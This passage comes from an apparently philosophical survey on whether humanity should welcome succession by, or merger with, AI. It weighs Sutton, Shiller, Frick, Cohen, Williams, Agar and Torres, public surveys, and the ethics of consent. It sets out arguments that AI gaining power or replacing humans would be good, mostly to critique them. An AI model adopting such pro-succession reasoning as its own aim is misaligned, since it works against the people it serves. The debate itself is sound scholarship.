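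Adoption is the best model for what Moravec had in mind. Adoptive parents have no special genetic tie to their child, but they bring the child up, and the child takes on some of their values and rejects others. Moravec's view therefore doesn't require the machines to have human ancestry, but it does require them to inherit values that people care about, and probably to be conscious, since few parents would take comfort in an heir that felt nothing. The comparison is weakest when it comes to the end of humanity, because raising children has never required a generation to be the last of its kind.

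The philosopher John Danaher argues that artificial offspring could make the lives of people today more meaningful. He builds on Samuel Scheffler's idea that much of what people do matters to them only because others will live after them. Someone searching for a cure for cancer, for example, might see little point in the work if everyone else were going to die soon after her. Danaher thinks artificial offspring could be the ones who live on. That is plausible for some projects. A mathematician could be glad that machines would use her theorem, but the cancer researcher would have less reason to care about successors that have no cells and so can't get cancer.

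### Sutton's argument that succession is inevitable

Richard Sutton, a computer scientist who shared the Turing Award for work on machines that learn by trial and error, expects succession whether people want it or not. He gave his reasons in a September 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel.

1. No government or organisation gives humanity a single point of view, and people do not agree on how to run the world.
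2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works.
3. They will not stop at human level, and will reach superintelligence.
4. Over time, the most intelligent beings around will gain resources and power.

Sutton concluded that succession will pass "to AI or to AI-enabled, augmented humans", so he would count a merger as one form of it.

Progress in AI has made the third step look fairly safe, but the others are less secure. Countries can restrain a technology without sharing a point of view. Dolly the sheep showed in 1996 that scientists could clone a mammal from an adult cell, and thirty years later nobody has credibly reported a cloned human. The fourth step assumes that intelligent systems will use their intelligence for themselves. A discussion on the forum LessWrong, *On Dwarkesh Patel’s Podcast With Richard Sutton*, includes the reply that a system's goals need not be its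 own, so "an intelligent servant is quite conceivable". Sutton could answer that competition will lead people to hand control to such servants, but this adds a premise, and rules might prevent the handover.

Sutton also encourages people to welcome succession. He sees it as one of the great stages in the history of the universe, after the formation of stars and planets and the origin of life. Lovelock took a similar pride in what would follow humans. In Sutton's view, living things copy themselves without understanding how they work, whereas people will understand the intelligence they design and be able to improve it. But this contrast doesn't fit current AI very well. Engineers train large neural networks without being able to explain most of what goes on inside them, much as parents raise children without understanding their brains.

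Sutton argued that people can choose whether to see the machines as offspring to celebrate or as strangers to fear. Patel accepted all four steps of Sutton's argument, but the idea of kinship did not reassure him. He pointed out that the Nazis were human, and that nobody would happily hand power to a future generation of them. He compared Sutton's openness to change with that of a Russian in the 1900s who was so tired of the tsar that he would accept any revolution.

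Patel has the stronger argument. How people choose to feel about the machines does not determine whether the machines feel anything or care about anyone, just as a mother's decision to be proud of her son does not make him kind. To show that succession would be good, Sutton needs a premise about the machines' values, but his four steps concern only their intelligence and power.

### Shiller's case for stepping aside

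Shiller (*In Defense of Artificial Replacement*, 2017) assumes that people will be able to build artificial minds that resemble natural ones in every morally important way, including consciousness and the ability to fall in love. He also assumes that it will be fairly easy to leave out human failings such as cruelty, ageing and desires that nothing can satisfy. Evolution shaped people to survive and reproduce, and their happiness was at best a side effect.

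Shiller adds the moral principle that people should greatly improve the lives of future generations when they would have to sacrifice comparatively little, even if this changes who will exist. Land, energy and effort are limited. Suppose a valley could support either a million humans or ten million artificial people whose lives were twice as good. Giving the valley to the artificial people would produce twenty times as much welfare. Shiller concludes that replacing humanity would be "the good and decent thing for us to do as a species".

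He rules out force and suicide and leaves people the right to have children. Each generation might be smaller than the one before. He thinks the last humans need not be lonely, since they would have their artificial offspring for company.

Most people accept that it would be wrong to ruin the climate for a small gain now, even though the victims would be different people from those who would otherwise have lived. Shiller argues that anyone who accepts this should also accept a duty to improve the future, because he finds no good way to separate the two. But a woman living through a famine caused by climate change has something to complain about, whoever she is, whereas nobody would suffer from the absence of an artificial utopia if people declined to replace themselves with artificial successors.

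Shiller replies that if benefits counted for nothing, almost every policy would be forbidden, since almost every policy harms someone in the far future. This shows that benefits can outweigh harms when people choose between policies, but not that people must pursue the greatest benefit available, let alone give up their own continuation for it.

To people who would rather improve humans, he replies that he thinks it will probably be easier to build good lives from scratch than to repair a body and brain that nobody designed for repair. Improved humans would also still need food and space. Merged people would still be part human, so on his reasoning they would be a poor use of resources compared with machines alone. Someone who favours merger because it would raise welfare may therefore have to favour succession instead.

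The argument could also apply to the successors. In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom consider digital minds that resemble Robert Nozick's "utility monsters", imaginary creatures that gain far more from resources than others lose by giving them up. Once engineers could build such minds, Shiller's happy artificial people would have the same reason to step aside that humans had, and so would each later model.

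The answer depends on whether the machines would be conscious. If artificial lives would be ten times as good as human ones, a simple calculation of expected welfare favours replacement even when there is only an 11% chance that the machines are conscious. Following that calculation would mean accepting an 89% chance of replacing humanity with machines that feel nothing. Shiller does not propose this gamble, as he assumes that conscious machines are possible. But he grants that it is very reasonable to doubt whether anyone could know they had built one.

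Shiller also accepts that some readers will treat his conclusion as evidence against his assumptions. *Sacrificing Humans for Insects and AI*, a critical review of recent work on the moral standing of animals and machines, describes the same choice. If certain principles imply that humanity should have much lower priority, readers can accept that conclusion or reject the principles, and the review does not say which is right. Rejecting a principle because of what it implies is legitimate, but less convincing from someone who would lose out if the principle were followed.

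### Whether humanity is valuable for its own sake

Frick (2017), in *On the survival of humanity*, compares two reasons for keeping humanity going. One is to maximise the number of happy lives. If this were the only reason, it would be no worse for trillions of people to live all at once and then die out than for the same number to live over a much longer period. The other, which Frick prefers, is that humanity has "final value", meaning it is valuable for its own sake, and that sustaining it is the right response.

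This blocks Shiller's calculation, because a person can cherish something without wanting to replace it with whatever scores highest. But Frick's account of what makes humanity special, as quoted by Finneron-Burns, lists capacities including language, rational thought, sensitivity to moral reasons, art and a sense of history. A machine could in principle have them all, so Frick's argument gives little reason to insist on human beings.

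A defender of Frick could cite the political philosopher G. A. Cohen, who argued for a "bias in favour of retaining what is of value", even when something better could take its place. *Partiality for Humanity and Enhancement* (Pugh, Kahane and Savulescu, 2016) illustrates this with the Great Pyramid. If builders could put up a finer pyramid, but only on the same site, many people would keep the old one because it is that particular pyramid. The paper also describes a family that keeps a shabby dining table because of the conversations they have had around it. Cohen thought people had both kinds of reason to preserve human beings as they are. He wouldn't even want to remove every bad trait, such as envy, because the bad traits belong to the whole that people cherish.

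Cohen allowed that a large enough improvement could outweigh this bias. His argument is also stronger against succession than against merger. Replacing humans with machines is like demolishing the pyramid, whereas a gradual merger is more like restoring it over many years, and masons can replace much of the stone before visitors stop seeing it as the original. The reason to keep an old thing is strongest when there is also room for the new one. If posthumans could live elsewhere, or if a few million unmodified people could keep some of the Earth, nobody would have to choose between Cohen's bias and a better future. Shiller similarly concedes that a token number of humans could be kept in small communities for the sake of diversity.

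### Williams on loyalty to humans

Sutton asks people to set aside their human perspective and take "the point of view of the universe". Williams (2006), in *The Human Prejudice*, denies that the universe has a point of view, so humans are neither important nor unimportant to it. Humans are important to humans, and Williams thinks this is enough to justify favouring them. For example, when people hear that human beings are trapped in a burning building, they send help without first checking how intelligent the victims are.

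Critics compare this attitude to racism. Williams answers that racists who had to justify themselves always made some further, false claim, such as that their victims were less intelligent. People who say "it's a human being" feel no need to add one.

He then imagines benevolent aliens who are better than humans at running peaceful societies. They decide that human attachments cause instability and painlessly remove those attachments, along with some human culture. In a harsher version, they conclude that this part of the universe will never improve until humans are gone. Someone who judged only by impartial principles might have to agree with them. Williams thinks the only question left at that point is "Which side are you on?"

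Pugh and colleagues question the burning building example. If everyone inside were permanently unconscious, the case for a rescue that required sacrifices would be much weaker, so rescuers seem to care mostly about minds. The authors then imagine that a human and a kindly alien with an equally rich mind are in different rooms and only one can be saved in time. It seems permissible to choose the human. They suggest that the history humans have shared while developing their abilities is a reason for this choice, but a weak one that applies only after people have met their duties to every being with such a mind.

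This is a fair limit on Williams's loyalty to humanity, though he would deny that people need a theory of minds to justify that loyalty. Even a stronger loyalty would not rule out a merger, because people are also loyal to their families. A grandmother who distrusts implants will probably side with grandchildren who have them against strangers who don't. Williams's aliens come from outside and impose their plans, so they are more like machines that take over than descendants who change.

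Toby Handfield expects loyalty to matter most as humanity nears its end. He argues that the main reasons for prolonging the species are partial and come from the attachments and projects of the last few generations. Impartial reasons, he argues, will probably come to favour ending it. If so, the last humans could face a tragic conflict between their duties to one another and a duty to let the species end.

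### Agar and the goods of a human life

The New Zealand philosopher Nicholas Agar accepts modest improvements to people but rejects radical ones, which would raise human abilities far beyond what is now possible. In *Humanity's End* (2010) he defends "species-relativism", the view that members of one species can rightly value experiences that have no value for members of another. For example, a man might spend a winter teaching his granddaughter chess and treasure the slow improvement in her game. If both could master chess in a second, he would have nothing to teach her. They might gain pleasures that no human can imagine, but on Agar's view the man has no reason to give up what he has for them.

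Bostrom had already suggested a reply in the title of his essay "Why I Want to Be a Posthuman When I Grow Up" (2008). A child of six cannot appreciate most of what adults enjoy, and may be horrified to hear that she will stop playing with her toys, yet growing up is usually good for her. Agar can answer that growing up, unlike becoming posthuman, is part of a human life. This difference is real, but it doesn't show that the posthuman life would be worse for the person living it.

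Species-relativism is also a weak reason to regret a world of posthumans. If each species has its own goods, posthumans would be right to value theirs, and children born posthuman would have lost nothing they once enjoyed. Agar gives people alive now a good reason to refuse radical enhancement for themselves, but much less reason to think a later world without humans would be bad.

He also offers a more cautious argument against uploading, modelled on Pascal's wager. Uploads may not be conscious, in which case a person who uploads loses everything. If they are conscious, the person gains less than it seems, because by then medicine would probably offer long and healthy lives in a biological body. The argument is even stronger if everyone uploads at once, because nobody would be left to notice a mistake and learn from it.

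### Three views of extinction

*If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction* (Torres, 2025) sorts views about human extinction into three groups. Equivalence views hold that extinction is bad only because of the suffering and early deaths on the way to it. Further-loss views hold that it is also bad because of what would be missing afterwards, such as happy lives, art or moral agents. Pro-extinctionist views hold that it would be better if humans no longer existed, although most of their supporters condemn killing.

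Up to the death of the last survivors, nearly everyone agrees that a catastrophe gets worse as more people die. At that point, equivalence theorists think the badness levels off, further-loss theorists think it jumps, and pro-extinctionists think things start to improve. Torres, who mostly accepts the equivalence view, adds that dying in a catastrophe that kills everyone might be worse than dying in any other, since nobody could take comfort in the thought that life would go on.

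Torres applies the positions to a superintelligence that kills everyone. The table adds a merger that leaves no members of *Homo sapiens*.

| View | Machines kill everyone | Everyone freely merges |
|---|---|---|
| Equivalence | Very bad | Not bad, if nobody suffers or dies early |
| Further loss | Very bad, and worse if the machines lack what matters | Bad if the merged lack what matters |
| Pro-extinction | The killing is bad, but the result is better | Better only if it ends what was wrong with human existence |

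The main difference between a merger and a killing is that people may survive a merger. But if Schneider is right that a person could die during an upgrade without anyone realising, a merger could kill eight billion people early, and an equivalence theorist should find that terrible.

On a further-loss view, whether it would matter depends on what the merged successors are like. Carl Sagan estimated that 500 trillion people could still live on Earth if humanity lasted ten million years at its current size. Later writers reached vastly larger totals by counting digital people in computer simulations. Someone who values the future for those digital lives would not see the disappearance of human bodies as the loss that matters, and might regret it more if people refused to become digital.

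Pro-extinctionists might like a merger least of all. Arthur Schopenhauer thought life swings between need and boredom, and a merged population that lived for a million years could experience a great deal of both. David Benatar, who thinks coming into existence is always a harm, prefers a "dying-extinction", in which people stop having children. A merger would satisfy him only if the merged population also stopped creating new minds.

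### What people say they would accept

Surveys suggest that most people dislike the idea of enhancing healthy brains. The Pew Research Center's *AI and Human Enhancement* (2022) reports a survey of 10,260 American adults about brain chips that would let people process information much faster. 13% thought widespread use would be good for society, 56% thought it would be bad, and 78% would not want a chip themselves. Yet 77% favoured brain chips that would help paralysed people move. The survey took place in November 2021, before anyone had a Neuralink implant, and opinions may have changed since.

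In *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (2019), Stefan Schubert, Lucius Caviola and Nadira Faber asked 2,507 people in Britain and the United States to compare a world without a catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of people and one that kills everyone. In one American study, 23% thought that going from 80% dead to everyone dead was worse than going from no deaths to 80% dead. The figure was 50% among those asked to consider the long-term consequences, and 77% among those told that humanity would go on to a far better future if it avoided extinction.

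In Torres's terms, many people start close to the equivalence view and move towards the further-loss view when someone describes what would be missing, so the results of a poll about successors could depend heavily on how vividly it described them. Neither survey asked whether happy machines would make up for the end of humans, so they give only indirect evidence about that.

*Why They Disagree*, by Özgecan Koçak, Phanish Puranam and Nghi Truong, examined experts' arguments instead of public opinion. The researchers used several language models to extract the reasoning of guests on Lex Fridman's podcast. Of 209 conclusions about existential risk, 87 were optimistic and 106 pessimistic. When the researchers paired opposing conclusions from different speakers, the conclusions in 82% of the pairs contradicted each other, mostly because the speakers made different forecasts or disagreed about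 what causes what. The AI scientist Yann LeCun and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy both treat human extinction as unacceptable, but LeCun expects the dangers to be manageable, while Yampolskiy thinks nobody can control a superintelligence permanently.

The debate about artificial companions was more about values and definitions. Eugenia Kuyda, who founded the companion app Replika, cited evidence that it reduces loneliness. The neuroscientist Andrew Huberman did not dispute the evidence, but he doubted that a relationship with an artificial partner was the same good. The dispute about successors looks more like this one. Frick and Shiller could agree about every capacity that future machines will have and still disagree about whether people should give way to them. Better forecasts would not settle that disagreement, though they might show whether the choice will ever arise.

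### Who could agree to a merger

The same merged population could come about in several ways. The outcome might be equally good in each case, but people could wrong one another in bringing it about. How it came about is also evidence of how good the outcome is likely to be.

If families merged with machines by choice over several centuries, the early adopters would live beside people who had declined. Everyone could see how the adopters fared, and those with regrets could warn the rest. Nobody would have to approve the whole change in advance. People would catch many mistakes this way, but not a gradual loss of consciousness that left behaviour unchanged.

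Choices made under competitive pressure reveal much less about what people want. A father who thinks implants are dangerous may buy one for his daughter because employers expect it. If every parent reasons this way, they could all end up in a merged world that none of them wanted. His consent to the operation is not consent to the world that made it necessary. A law against requiring implants for jobs would take an option away from employers, but it would restore the father's more important option to refuse an implant without disqualifying his daughter from work.

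A merger imposed by a few would be wrong even if it turned out well. Suppose a company controlled everyone's implants and sent out an update that tied people's thinking to its AI without telling them. If people were grateful afterwards, that would prove little, since the update could have caused their gratitude. Williams's aliens also reform humans without asking them, which is wrong even if the aliens are sincere and the humans end up happier.

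Sutton told Patel that change should be voluntary, which is hard to reconcile with his claim that succession is inevitable. If succession will happen whatever people decide, they can at most choose how to take part. The first step of his argument, that humanity has no unified point of view, creates another difficulty, because it implies that nobody can accept succession on humanity's behalf. Maheshwari, in *If Now Isn't the Most Influential Time Ever, When Is?*, a review of Ord's *The Precipice*, makes a related point about treating humanity as a single agent. A group normally needs a way of making decisions to count as an agent, and humanity seems to lack one. A world referendum would provide one, but even a 90% vote in favour would leave 800 million people against, and the majority has no obvious right to have the minority's brains altered.

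No vote could include people who have not been born. That alone is not a decisive objection, because nobody agreed to be born human either, and parents choose a child's first language without asking the child. Jürgen Habermas worried that people whose parents had designed them might not see themselves as the authors of their own lives. Joel Feinberg argued that children have a right to an "open future", so parents should not close off important choices before the child is old enough to make them.

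An implant that a young woman could have removed at eighteen might respect that right. In the Pew survey, 59% said brain chips would be more acceptable if people could turn the effects on and off. But a complete merger is, by definition, one she could not simply switch off. Her parents would have made the choice for her, and probably for her children as well. Unmodified parents also choose for their children, who might miss out on abilities they would have loved, but an unmodified eighteen-year-old could still decide to merge.
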